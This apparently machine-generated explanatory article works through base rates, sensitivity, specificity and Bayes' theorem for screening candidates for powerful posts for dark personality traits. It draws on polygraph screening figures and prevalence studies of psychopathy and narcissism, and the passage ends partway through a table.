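# Base rates and false positives in screening for rare dangerous traits

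## What is screened for, and the four possible results

Screening means giving the same test to everyone in a group to find the few who have some condition. Hospitals screen for cancers, and some government agencies screen their employees for spies. Some researchers would like to screen candidates for very powerful positions to find those with a dangerous personality, meaning a disposition to disregard other people's suffering or even enjoy it. In all these programmes, when the condition is rare, a test that distinguishes fairly well between people who have it and people who don't will still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

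Suppose 1,000 people are candidates for powerful posts, and 10 of them have a dangerous trait. A test catches 8 of the 10 and clears 90% of the 990 harmless candidates. It wrongly flags the other 99, so 99 of the 107 people it flags are harmless. Harmless candidates outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them produces more flags than the test's 80% success rate among the dangerous ones.

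### The traits

Proposals for screening powerful people focus mostly on what psychologists call the dark traits. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, usually with a cynical view of them. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with entitlement and a hunger for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive, often antisocial behaviour. Sadism is enjoyment of other people's suffering, whether one causes it or only watches. These four make up the "dark tetrad". Researchers also study related traits such as spitefulness, a willingness to accept harm to oneself in order to harm someone else.

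Dębski, Pałczyński and colleagues (2026) report in *Short Dark Tetrad* that the word "dark" has been criticised as sensational and stigmatising, but they keep it, mainly because it is in the names of the established tests. *Self-Construal as a Predictor of Antagonistic Personality Traits* uses the term "Antagonistic Tetrad" for the same four traits.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, which has led many psychologists to suspect a common core. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being. This definition covers both a torturer who wants his victims to suffer and an official who does not care whether they suffer.

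Malevolence in this sense is a matter of degree. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), the essay behind much of the interest in screening, points out that plenty of people flatter their superiors and enjoy an opponent's mishaps, while very few would kill their former friends to consolidate power. The questionnaires also treat traits as matters of degree. In the Short Dark Tetrad, which Dębski and colleagues tested in Polish on 931 adults, respondents rate their agreement with 28 statements from one to five. A person can agree with the sadism statement "It's funny when idiots fall flat on their face" and be no danger to anybody. One of the narcissism statements is "People see me as a natural leader", which may well be true of a candidate for high office.

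There are no "cases" of malevolence until somebody draws a line on the trait and counts the people above it. *What is malevolence?* notes that familiar labels such as "psychopath" and "narcissist" also rest on relatively arbitrary lines. Where the line is drawn also determines how common the trait is. This line is different from the cutoff, which is the test score above which a person is flagged. Since no test follows the trait perfectly, some people will be above the line but below the cutoff, or the reverse, and these are the test's errors.

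Having the trait is also different from doing harm. *What is malevolence?* uses "malevolent actor" to mean someone with a worryingly higher probability of harmful behaviour than other people. The 8 candidates the test correctly flags in the example have the trait, but they would not necessarily all have abused their office. Even a perfect test would not make office safe, because much of the world's trouble comes from incompetence and indifference, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge.

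Existing measures can also give less dangerous people higher scores. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most widely used scales, has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because people with good self-control are less likely to be convicted or diagnosed. But adding up all 20 items would give the more impulsive person the higher score.

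### The proposal to screen the powerful

Althaus and Baumann begin with Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and see signs of sadism and extreme narcissism in all three. They argue that people with strong dark traits want power more than others do and may be better at getting it. Once in power, such people can start wars, wreck institutions and kill on an enormous scale. Future technology could make the damage much larger and perhaps permanent, for instance if such a dictator gained control of advanced AI. They conclude that keeping these people out of the most powerful positions would be very valuable.

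They acknowledge weaknesses in this argument. Historians may see malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm, which would inflate the apparent link between character and atrocity. Political instability and extremist ideologies may explain more than personality does. They also call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to several of the broader risks "fairly weak". Still, it seems hard to deny the more modest claim that a ruler's character can make a substantial difference, at least in an autocracy.

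According to the essay, a test is needed because voters and colleagues judge character badly. Churchill, for example, pitied Chamberlain for having trusted Hitler, but said he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Even when people suspected the truth, accusing someone was often dangerous, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. A test that everyone trusted would turn private suspicion into common knowledge.

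Althaus and Baumann call for measures of malevolence that are hard to manipulate, unlike current interviews and questionnaires, in which a clever person can lie. They have in mind heads of government and chief executives, and also mention the "human-in-the-loop" in some plans for building safe AI, meaning the person or group whose feedback shapes the behaviour of increasingly capable systems. Possible methods include reports from former associates, background checks and brain scans that record a person's reaction to others in pain. They suggest the results might be used as in top-secret security clearances, for which investigators interview former spouses and neighbours and read psychiatric records. People wouldn't accept this for a routine job, but they do where the stakes are high enough. *Risks from malevolent actors*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes up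 the idea. It suggests that non-malevolence could become a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies, and adds that very little work on the topic exists.

No manipulation-proof measure is available yet, according to *What is malevolence?*, but some researchers are trying to develop measures that are harder to fake. Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, had 395 workers in Spain play through a science-fiction story about a space base, in which some of the choices served as test items. The game scores agreed only loosely with the same people's scores on a standard questionnaire, with correlations between 0.19 for psychopathy and 0.40 for sadism (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The game may pick up what people hide on a questionnaire, or it may measure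 something else. The study can't be used to tell which, because the researchers had no independent measure of who was malevolent and none of the participants were competing for a job.

Althaus and Baumann list several ways in which a good measure could still do damage. A government might brand its opponents psychopaths, and it may be unfair to judge people by innate traits they cannot change. They also concede, in a single sentence, that an imperfect test will label some people highly malevolent who are not and will miss some who are, but they do not work out how many of either to expect. This is a large omission because they hope a trusted result could stop a malevolent person's rise to power, and such a result would stop a wrongly flagged person just as effectively.

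### The four possible results

Each candidate either has the trait or does not, and the test either flags or clears them, so the 1,000 candidates fall into four groups. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Has the trait | Does not have the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test flags** | 8 correctly flagged | 99 false positives | 107 |
| **Test clears** | 2 false negatives | 891 correctly cleared | 893 |
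| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person the test flags who does not have the trait, and a false negative is a person the test clears who does have it. "Positive" means only that the test flagged the person, not that the result is good.

Three percentages generate the whole table:

- The base rate is the share of the people screened who have the trait before any test is given: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
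- Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom the test clears: 891 of 990, or 90%.

Sensitivity and specificity each concern one column of the table, so neither depends on how the 1,000 candidates divide between the columns. The base rate describes that division, so it depends on the group being screened. A company selling a test can truthfully quote its sensitivity and specificity without knowing how many of its customers' candidates are dangerous, but whoever runs the programme needs all three figures.

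The share of people a test classifies correctly is a poor measure of its performance when the trait is rare. This test classifies 899 out of 1,000 people correctly, or about 90%. Clearing everybody without testing would be correct for 990 of them, but would miss all 10 people who have the trait.

The closest real parallel is the polygraph, a lie detector that records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. A National Research Council committee reviewed it for the US Department of Energy in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test set to catch 80% of the spies. Eight spies fail the test and 2 pass. Among the loyal employees, 8,392 pass and 1,598 fail. Investigators would then have to find the 8 spies among 1,606 people, and the committee thought even this assumed a better test than polygraph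 research gave reason to expect. With a stricter threshold for failing someone, only 39 loyal employees fail and the test classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Fienberg, the committee's chair, called neither possibility acceptable in the 2002 statement presenting its findings, also titled *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*.

### Screening everybody and testing a suspect

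These numbers apply to screening, where most of the people tested have given no cause for suspicion. The same test gives different results for a group of suspects. Suppose investigators already have evidence against 20 people, and 10 of them have the trait. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 8 of the 10 who have it and 1 of the 10 who don't, so eight of the nine flags would be correct. The test is no more accurate than before. More of its flags are correct because the investigators' earlier work removed 980 harmless people from the group.

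The examiner can also ask a more specific question when investigating a known event. The National Research Council gives the example "Did you take the file home yesterday?" An employee in general screening is instead asked something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", and may honestly not know what counts. Job applicants are even harder to assess, because the examiner has to infer future conduct from past conduct of another kind, such as spying from lies about drug use. Screening for malevolence is similar to screening applicants, because there is usually no event to ask about and the aim is to predict how people would behave with a degree of power they may never have held. Fienberg noted that the polygraph's accuracy probably depends on why people are taking it, for example as criminal suspects or as job applicants. A sensitivity or specificity measured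 on suspects may therefore be the wrong figure to use in a table like the one above.

An agency can also reduce false positives by screening fewer people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department cut its polygraph programme in 2006 and 2007 from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in its most sensitive posts. If the test wrongly failed 16% of loyal employees, as in the committee's first example, 20,000 tests would produce about 3,200 false positives and 2,500 tests about 400. But the probability that someone who fails is a spy would stay the same unless spies are more common in the sensitive posts than elsewhere. The same is true of testing only candidates for positions of great power, unless the dangerous trait is more common among them.

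## Working out what a positive result means when the target is rare

When a test flags a candidate, the people deciding what to do next need to know how likely that candidate is to have the trait. This probability is the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the trait. In the example of the 1,000 candidates, the test flags 107 people and 8 of them have the trait, so the positive predictive value is 8 divided by 107, or about 7.5%. The false positive index is the number of people wrongly flagged for each person correctly flagged, which here is 99 divided by 8, or about 12.

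A flag is still informative. An untested candidate has a 1% chance of having the trait, a flagged candidate a 7.5% chance, and a cleared candidate about a 0.2% chance (2 in 893). The flag raises the probability more than sevenfold, but a flagged candidate is still probably harmless because the starting probability was only 1%.

### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a screening test it takes this form:

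Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The part before the division sign is the share of all candidates who have the trait and test positive. The part in square brackets adds the share who test positive without having the trait, so it covers all positive results. In the example, this gives (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ [(0.80 × 0.01) + (0.10 × 0.99)], or 0.008 ÷ 0.107, which is again about 7.5%. Multiplying both numbers by 1,000 gives the earlier 8 and 107.

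The arithmetic is easier in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. With 10 dangerous candidates and 990 harmless ones, the odds that a random candidate has the trait are 10 to 990, or 1:99. These are the prior odds, meaning the odds before the test. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a result occurs among people with the trait than among people without it. The test flags 80% of dangerous candidates and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. Bayes' theorem then becomes a single multiplication:

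Odds after the result = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a flagged candidate, multiplying the prior odds of 1:99 by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives odds of 8:99. Dividing 8 by the sum of 8 and 99 converts these odds to a probability, which is again 7.5%.

The calculation works the same way for a cleared candidate. The test clears 20% of dangerous candidates and 90% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio of a clear result is 20 ÷ 90, or two-ninths. Multiplying 1:99 by two-ninths gives 2:891, which matches the 2 false negatives and the 891 people correctly cleared.

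In the odds form, the prior odds depend only on which people the programme screens, and the likelihood ratio depends only on the test and its cutoff, provided the test works equally well in every group. A screener who learns that the trait is rarer than expected can therefore lower the prior odds and keep the same likelihood ratio.

### The same test at other base rates

Suppose the same test, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, screens four groups of 10,000 candidates that differ only in how common the trait is.

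| Base rate | Have the trait | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 4% | 400 | 320 | 960 | 25% |
| 12% | 1,200 | 960 | 880 | 52% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, because most people in all four groups are harmless. The number of correct flags rises from 8 to 960, because there are more dangerous people. A flag is slightly more likely to be right than wrong when 12% of the group has the trait, but it is wrong more than 99 times in 100 when only 0.1% has it.

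An uncertain base rate therefore makes the chance that a flag is correct uncertain too. Someone who knows only that between 1% and 4% of candidates have the trait can conclude only that between 1 in 13 and 1 in 4 flagged candidates have it, even if the test's publisher has measured its accuracy carefully.

For at least half of the flagged candidates to be real cases, the test must make no more wrong flags than correct ones. At a base rate of 1%, the test correctly flags 8 of every 1,000 candidates, so it can wrongly flag at most 8 of the 990 harmless ones. That requires a specificity of about 99.2%, compared with 90% in the example. At a base rate of 0.1%, it correctly flags 8 of every 10,000 candidates and can wrongly flag at most 8 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so the required specificity rises to about 99.92%. The corresponding likelihood ratios are 99 and 999.

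Better sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value very little. If the test caught all 10 dangerous candidates in the original example and still wrongly flagged 99 harmless ones, the value would rise only from 7.5% to 9.2%. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% instead would increase it to about 45%.

A specificity as high as 99.92% is also hard to verify. Even if all 931 adults in Dębski and colleagues' study of the Short Dark Tetrad were harmless, such a test would wrongly flag fewer than one of them on average. A researcher who saw no wrong flags in a sample of that size could not tell whether the true specificity was 99.92% or 99.8%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the lower figure would mean more than twice as many wrong flags as correct ones.

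### Doing better than the base rate alone

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that for a test to be efficient, clinicians who use it to classify patients or predict how they will fare must make more correct decisions than they would from the base rate alone. If 90% of a hospital's patients recover, a clinician can predict recovery for all of them and be right 90% of the time without testing anybody. Meehl and Rosen found most published tests difficult or impossible to judge by this standard, partly because test publishers almost never reported base rates.

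The share of correct decisions is the base rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of people without the trait times the specificity. Vrieze calls this the hit rate in the lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*. In the example, it is (0.01 × 0.80) + (0.99 × 0.90), or 89.9%. Clearing everybody would be correct 99% of the time, so the test falls short of Meehl and Rosen's standard by about nine percentage points.

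There is a simple way to see when a test will pass. Start from a policy of clearing everybody, and then switch to the test. Each dangerous candidate the test flags turns a wrong decision into a right one, and each harmless candidate it flags turns a right decision into a wrong one. The test comes out ahead only if its correct flags outnumber its wrong ones, which is the same as a positive predictive value above 50%. With a likelihood ratio of 8, this happens once the base rate is above 1 in 9, or about 11%. At a base rate of 12%, the test is right about 88.8% of the time and clearing everybody is right 88% of the time. At 4% the test is right 89.6% of the time, but clearing everybody is right 96% of the time. (When more than half of a group has the trait, the policy to beat is flagging everybody.)

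This standard helps buyers avoid being misled when a seller advertises a test as "90% accurate", but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should use the test, because it counts all errors equally. If missing a dangerous candidate is much worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one, a test that makes more mistakes overall may still be the better choice.

### The National Research Council's polygraph calculations

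Fienberg's committee also objected that the percentage of correct decisions depends on how often examiners decline to give a verdict. An examiner who calls the difficult cases inconclusive and leaves them out of the count can look very accurate. In nine sets of results from screening studies at the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of cases in which examiners gave no opinion ranged from zero to half.

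The committee used the accuracy index instead. A polygraph test produces a score, and the examiner fails everyone above some cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more liars but also fails more truthful people. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of liars caught against the share of truthful people failed at every possible cutoff, and the accuracy index is the area under this curve. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truth-teller. With an index of 0.8, the liar would score higher in 8 out of 10 such pairs on average.

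The index is useful because it describes the test independently of the cutoff and the base rate. For the same reason, it cannot be used on its own to judge how far to trust a flag. An examiner who knows that exactly one of two people is lying is in effect working with a base rate of 50%, while an employer screening for spies faces a much lower one. The index also differs from the percentage correct at a particular cutoff. If the cutoff is set so that liars and truth-tellers are equally likely to be classified correctly, a test with an index of 0.90 classifies about 81.8% of each group correctly.

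To show how much the base rate matters, the committee imagined giving one test, with an accuracy index of 0.90, to two groups of 10,000 people. One group is the laboratory workforce, which includes 10 spies. The other is a group of criminal suspects, 5,000 of whom are guilty. The table shows how many people fail at three cutoffs.

| Share of guilty people caught | Guilty suspects who fail | Innocent suspects who fail | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail |
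|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 8 | 1,598 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 170 | 5 | 340 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 19 | 2 | 39 |

Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who fail the polygraph are guilty, whereas between 95% and 99.5% of the employees who fail it are innocent of spying. A police officer could therefore be right, from experience, that the polygraph works well on suspects, but badly wrong to recommend it for screening a workforce.

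As the cutoff becomes stricter, the percentage of correct decisions falls among suspects, from 82% to 73% to 60%. Among employees it rises, from 84% to 97% to 99.5%, even though the test catches fewer spies.

When the test catches 80% of spies, it fails about 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. This ratio is the false positive index. The committee proposed it because it makes the trade-off easy to see, but it contains the same information as the positive predictive value, which equals 1 ÷ (1 + false positive index). With an index of 200, about 1 in 201 people who fail, or 0.5%, is a spy.

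Real polygraph screening probably has an accuracy index below 0.90, so Fienberg's committee also did the calculation for weaker tests. It assumed that 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy and that the test must catch 80% of spies. For each spy caught, the number of loyal employees who fail would then be at least 208 with an accuracy index of 0.90, 452 with 0.80, 634 with 0.70 and 741 with 0.60. The 208 differs slightly from the 200 above, apparently because of rounding. The figures assume that the scores of liars and truth-tellers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The committee warned against taking them literally, but expected any realistic model to give numbers of the same order of magnitude. Under this model, the invented test for dangerous candidates would have an accuracy index of about 0.93, so that example assumes a more accurate test than the committee's did.

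The committee concluded that the base rate is "by far the most important" influence on the false positive index. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows why:

False positive index = odds against having the trait ÷ likelihood ratio of a flag

Among the employees, the odds against any one person being a spy are 999 to 1. At the cutoff that catches 80% of spies, the test also fails about 16% of loyal employees, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Dividing 999 by 5 gives about 200 loyal employees failed for every spy caught. Among the suspects, the odds against guilt are 1 to 1, so the same division gives 0.2, or one innocent person for every five guilty ones. The ratio of false to true positives is therefore 999 times higher among the employees than among the suspects. Improving the test's accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.90 reduces that ratio by a factor of less than 4. Moving the cutoff from 80% detection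 to 20% reduces it by a factor of about 10, but the test then misses 8 spies out of 10.

This ranking depends on which groups and tests one compares. In the formula, making the likelihood ratio ten times as high raises the odds that a positive result is correct exactly as much as making the prior odds of the trait ten times as high. The base rate matters more because it can differ a thousandfold between groups, while available tests differ much less. In 2003 the committee knew of no lie-detection method with better proven accuracy than the polygraph. A very accurate test could make up for a low base rate, but no one has invented one yet.

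Real base rates for espionage may be much lower than 1 in 1,000. The committee mentioned one major spy caught in the Federal Bureau of Investigation, out of perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If the true number of spies were ten times as high, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000. An agent who failed a test with a likelihood ratio of 5 would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a spy.

A pass can mislead people too. At the strictest cutoff in the table, 9,959 employees pass and 8 of them are spies, or about 1 in 1,245, which is barely lower than the 1 in 1,000 before testing. Yet the committee found that counterintelligence officials widely believe passing the polygraph clears a person of suspicion. That belief is especially doubtful at agencies whose tests fail few people. The Defense Department reported that about 3% of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations produced a significant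 response or useful information. The committee calculated that a test failing 3% of employees would catch 48% of serious violators if its accuracy index were 0.90, 25% if it were 0.80 and only 14% if it were 0.70.

### Confusing the two probabilities

The test in the example flags 80% of dangerous candidates, but only 7.5% of the candidates it flags are dangerous. These two conditional probabilities are easy to confuse, but they describe different groups. Sensitivity is the share of the 10 people with the trait whom the test flags, and positive predictive value is the share of the 107 flagged people who have the trait. In the same way, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people are professional basketball players.

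The exact relation between them is:

Positive predictive value = sensitivity × (share of people with the trait ÷ share of people flagged)

In the example, the predictive value is 80% × (1% ÷ 10.7%), or 7.5%. It equals the sensitivity only when the test flags exactly as many people as have the trait. Here the test flags more than ten times as many, so anyone who mistakes the sensitivity for the predictive value overstates a flagged person's chance of having the trait by the same factor.

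*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen noticed their colleagues treating inverse conditional probabilities as equal. Later experiments reproduced this mistake, but mostly with hypothetical problems in which the experimenter supplied the base rates, so participants may simply have been careless with someone else's numbers. In the paper's own study, participants estimated the base rates themselves. They still treated the two conditional probabilities as equal while giving different base rates for the two characteristics, which is mathematically inconsistent.

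Doctors make similar errors. Galloway (2011), in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, describes a question that an earlier researcher, Eddy, asked an informal group of about 100 physicians. A patient has a 1% risk of breast cancer, and her mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, looks malignant. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and correctly identifies 90.4% of patients without cancer. The probability that she has cancer is 7.7%, but about 95% of the physicians estimated roughly 75%, which is close to the test's sensitivity of 79.2%.

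Galloway then asked a question with the same figures as the running example. An experienced pathologist is 99% sure that a patient has tumour A and thinks there is a 1% chance of tumour B. A stain that reacts with 80% of B tumours and 10% of A tumours then comes back positive. The chance of tumour B is now 7.5%. The 43 consultant pathologists who answered did no better than medical students. Their estimates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 29.7%. Thirty per cent gave at least five times the correct figure, and a third gave half the correct figure or less.

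The median answer was 10%, close to the right one, so these doctors did not all make the mistake that Eddy reported. Some of them may have simply repeated the stain's error rate, but the survey didn't ask for their reasoning. The sample was also small, and only about half of the consultants who took part answered this question. Even so, the spread is worrying, because colleagues with the same evidence would have reached opposite conclusions about the same patient.

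*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* distinguishes two closely linked errors. The inverse fallacy is mistaking the sensitivity for the positive predictive value. Base-rate neglect is underweighting or ignoring how common the condition is, so that a positive result seems nearly conclusive even for a rare disease. The paper attributes both errors mainly to how people picture the problem rather than to bad arithmetic. It also cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed to solve a breast cancer problem of this kind.

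People can neglect base rates even when the rates are not especially low. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found some neglect in many surgeons' answers, and gives the example of a suspected wrist fracture with a prior probability of 5%. After a positive scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity, the probability of a fracture is only about 15%.

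### Counts instead of percentages

If people picture the problem wrongly, presenting it differently should help. The most thoroughly tested way to do this is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts of people from a single group. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents a version of the mammogram problem this way. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. A reader can add 80 and 950 to see that 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results, or about 7.8%, have cancer.

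This works because the counts already include the base rate. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes natural frequencies as preserving the structure of the sample and showing which people belong to which group. Rewriting "80%" as "80 in 100" and "10%" as "10 in 100" isn't enough, because those figures describe equal numbers of dangerous and harmless people. A reader who compared them would conclude that 80 of 90 flagged candidates were dangerous.

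People reliably do better when a problem gives counts instead of probabilities, but most still get the answer wrong. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, cited by Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that about 4% of participants solved the problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts. In their own experiment, Weber and colleagues found that many people who received counts converted them back into probabilities and then struggled with the harder calculation.

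How much counts help varies with the people and the task. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* answered correctly 7% of the time with probabilities and 45% with counts, averaged over four tasks. On the task where counts helped most, the figures were 1% and 59%. Managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* started higher but gained less, answering correctly 19.7% of the time with percentages and 38.8% with counts. Managers are perhaps the closest of these groups to the people who would read screening results about candidates for high office, and even with counts most of their answers were wrong.

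People given percentages may also not realise that they have misunderstood them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody worked out the right answer from percentages, while almost 30% did from counts. Yet both groups rated the information about equally useful.

A tree diagram helps further. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compared text with trees that split the whole group into people with and without the condition, then split each of those by test result. Trees raised the share of correct answers from 6% to 22% when the problem used probabilities, and from 42% to 60% when it used counts. The tree of counts was also the quickest to use, with a median time of just under three minutes, compared with more than four and a half minutes for either kind of text. In the example, the tree would split 1,000 candidates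 into 10 with the trait and 990 without it, then split the 10 into 8 positives and 2 negatives, and the 990 into 99 positives and 891 negatives.

Counts may be less convenient when one test follows another. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) ran a randomised trial with medical and psychology students to test whether odds and likelihood ratios could be used instead in these cases. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* concludes from earlier research that no single aid has worked consistently across tasks, formats and groups of people. It would be safer for a screening programme to print the positive predictive value and the counts behind it on the report than to rely on each reader to work out the value.

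Interpreting a positive result still requires a base rate. Participants in these experiments are usually given it in the question, but Galloway points out that pathologists rarely have a clear figure for how common a disease is among the relevant patients. Screening for malevolence is harder still, because everyone has the trait to some degree and the base rate therefore also depends on where the screener sets the cutoff.

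## Deciding what counts as a case and how common it is

The running example assumes that 1% of candidates have a dangerous trait. A real programme has to get this figure from research, and published estimates for the general population range from about 0.5% to more than 6%. Much of this variation arises because researchers defined a case differently.

### Psychopathy

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 15 studies with 16 samples and 11,497 adults, none recruited from prisons or clinics. It estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopathic, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.6% to 7.9%. Prevalence in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%, far more variation than chance would produce.

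The estimates vary partly with the instrument used. In studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised or its short version, the combined figure was 1.2% (interval 0% to 3.7%). In the other studies, most of which used self-report questionnaires, it was 5.4% (interval 1.9% to 9.5%).

To use the full checklist, an assessor interviews the person, reads their case files and scores each of the 20 items from 0 to 2. Most researchers call a person a psychopath at 30 points out of 40, but some also use a cutoff of 25 for a milder, "subclinical" form. Sanz-García and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of homicide offenders that put the share of psychopaths at 27.8% with a cutoff of 30 and 34.4% with a cutoff of 25. Lowering the cutoff by five points therefore increased the number of cases by almost a quarter.

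The checklist's author developed it by studying prisoners, and three of its items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of crimes a person has committed. Someone who scored zero on all three would need 30 of the remaining 34 points to count as a psychopath. *What is malevolence?* favors the 4.5% figure because the people most likely to do lasting damage from positions of power are those who have never been convicted.

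That is a good reason to distrust the 1.2%, but the 4.5% has a weakness too. Seven of the 16 samples consisted of university students, whose combined figure was 8.1%. The combined figure for the six samples from the wider community was only 1.9%, with an interval of 0% to 5%. The other three samples came from companies and other organisations and had the highest rates. When the researchers allowed for the type of sample, the difference between the checklist and the other instruments fell just short of statistical significance, so some of the apparent effect of the instrument may be due to differences in the people tested.

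The make-up of the candidate pool also affects the base rate. In the six studies with usable figures, 7.9% of men and 2.9% of women counted as psychopaths. If those rates held for a pool that was 80% male, its base rate would be about 6.9%.

*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same researchers, reported much lower numbers. The researchers gave 682 people a general personality test and applied six definitions of psychopathy drawn from competing theories. A trait counted as present if a person scored at least one standard deviation from the average in the relevant direction, as roughly a sixth of people do on a bell curve. Under most of the definitions, people with at least 75% of the listed traits were classed as having clinical psychopathy, and those with at least 60% as having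 the subclinical form. The researchers put the clinical rate at around 0.55% and the subclinical at around 1.65%, or about 4 and 11 people in their sample. They concluded that warnings about large numbers of psychopaths in society are alarmist.

The six definitions gave consistently low rates, which is some evidence that the choice of theory matters less than it might seem. But the researchers set all six cutoffs relative to the average of their own sample, so they would find the same number of psychopaths even if everyone in Spain became equally more callous. This method can identify people who are unusual for their society, but not how many are callous enough to be dangerous.

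### Narcissism and the Dark Factor

One survey has produced two very different figures for the prevalence of narcissistic personality disorder. Interviewers questioned 34,653 American adults face to face in 2004 and 2005. According to *Prevalence, correlates, disability, and comorbidity of DSM-IV narcissistic personality disorder* (2008), 6.2% of them had the disorder at some point in their lives (7.7% of the men and 4.8% of the women).

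As *What is malevolence?* explains, this figure counts anyone with at least five of nine symptoms if at least one symptom caused problems in their work or social life. Other researchers reanalysed the same survey answers, counting a symptom only if that symptom itself caused distress or impairment, and the rate fell to 1.0%.

The stricter rule makes sense for a psychiatrist deciding who needs treatment. It suits a screening programme much less well, because a narcissist who suffers no distress and does well at work is more likely to reach high office than one who is struggling badly. *What is malevolence?* makes this point and describes the 1.0% figure as a substantial underestimate. By the same reasoning, even the 6.2% figure leaves out some relevant people, since it counts only people with at least one harmful symptom. A meta-analysis that used the 1.0% figure for this survey estimated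 an overall prevalence of 1.9%, with an interval of 0.1% to 5.6%.

General malevolence has no official list of symptoms, unlike narcissistic personality disorder. The closest thing to one is the Dark Factor, a proposed common core of the dark traits, defined as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, at other people's expense, while holding beliefs that justify doing so. More than two million people have taken a questionnaire about it on a public website, rating statements from one to five. Someone who gave a mildly "dark" answer to every statement would average four. About 3% of respondents score at least that high, and *What is malevolence?* describes such answers as concerning in someone with significant influence over transformative AI.

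This 3% is a weak estimate of a base rate. The respondents chose to visit a website about dark personality, so they may differ from the general population, and it is hard to say in which direction. An average of four is only a convenient cutoff, and no study has linked it to any particular level of danger. People may also hide their dark traits, even when nothing is at stake.

Classifying people by their answer to a single question gives still higher rates. In a public dataset of more than 37,000 people who answered the 16-statement version, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. Some respondents may have been joking or thinking of one hated person. A programme that treated everyone who agreed with one of these statements as malevolent would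 count roughly one person in six or one in five as a case, depending on the statement.

A programme that screens for several traits also needs to avoid counting people twice. If 4.5% of a population are psychopaths and 6.2% are narcissists, then between 6.2% and 10.7% are at least one of the two. The lower figure applies if every psychopath is also a narcissist, and the higher one if nobody is both. Because people high in one dark trait tend to be high in others, the true figure is probably below 10.7%.

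### How the definition changes the meaning of a flag

The next table applies the invented test, with its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to a group with each of these base rates.

| What counts as a case | Share of people | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychopathy in the Spanish study | 0.55% | 4% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, every counted symptom harmful | 1.0% | 7.5% |
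| Psychopathy on the clinical checklist | 1.2% | 9% |
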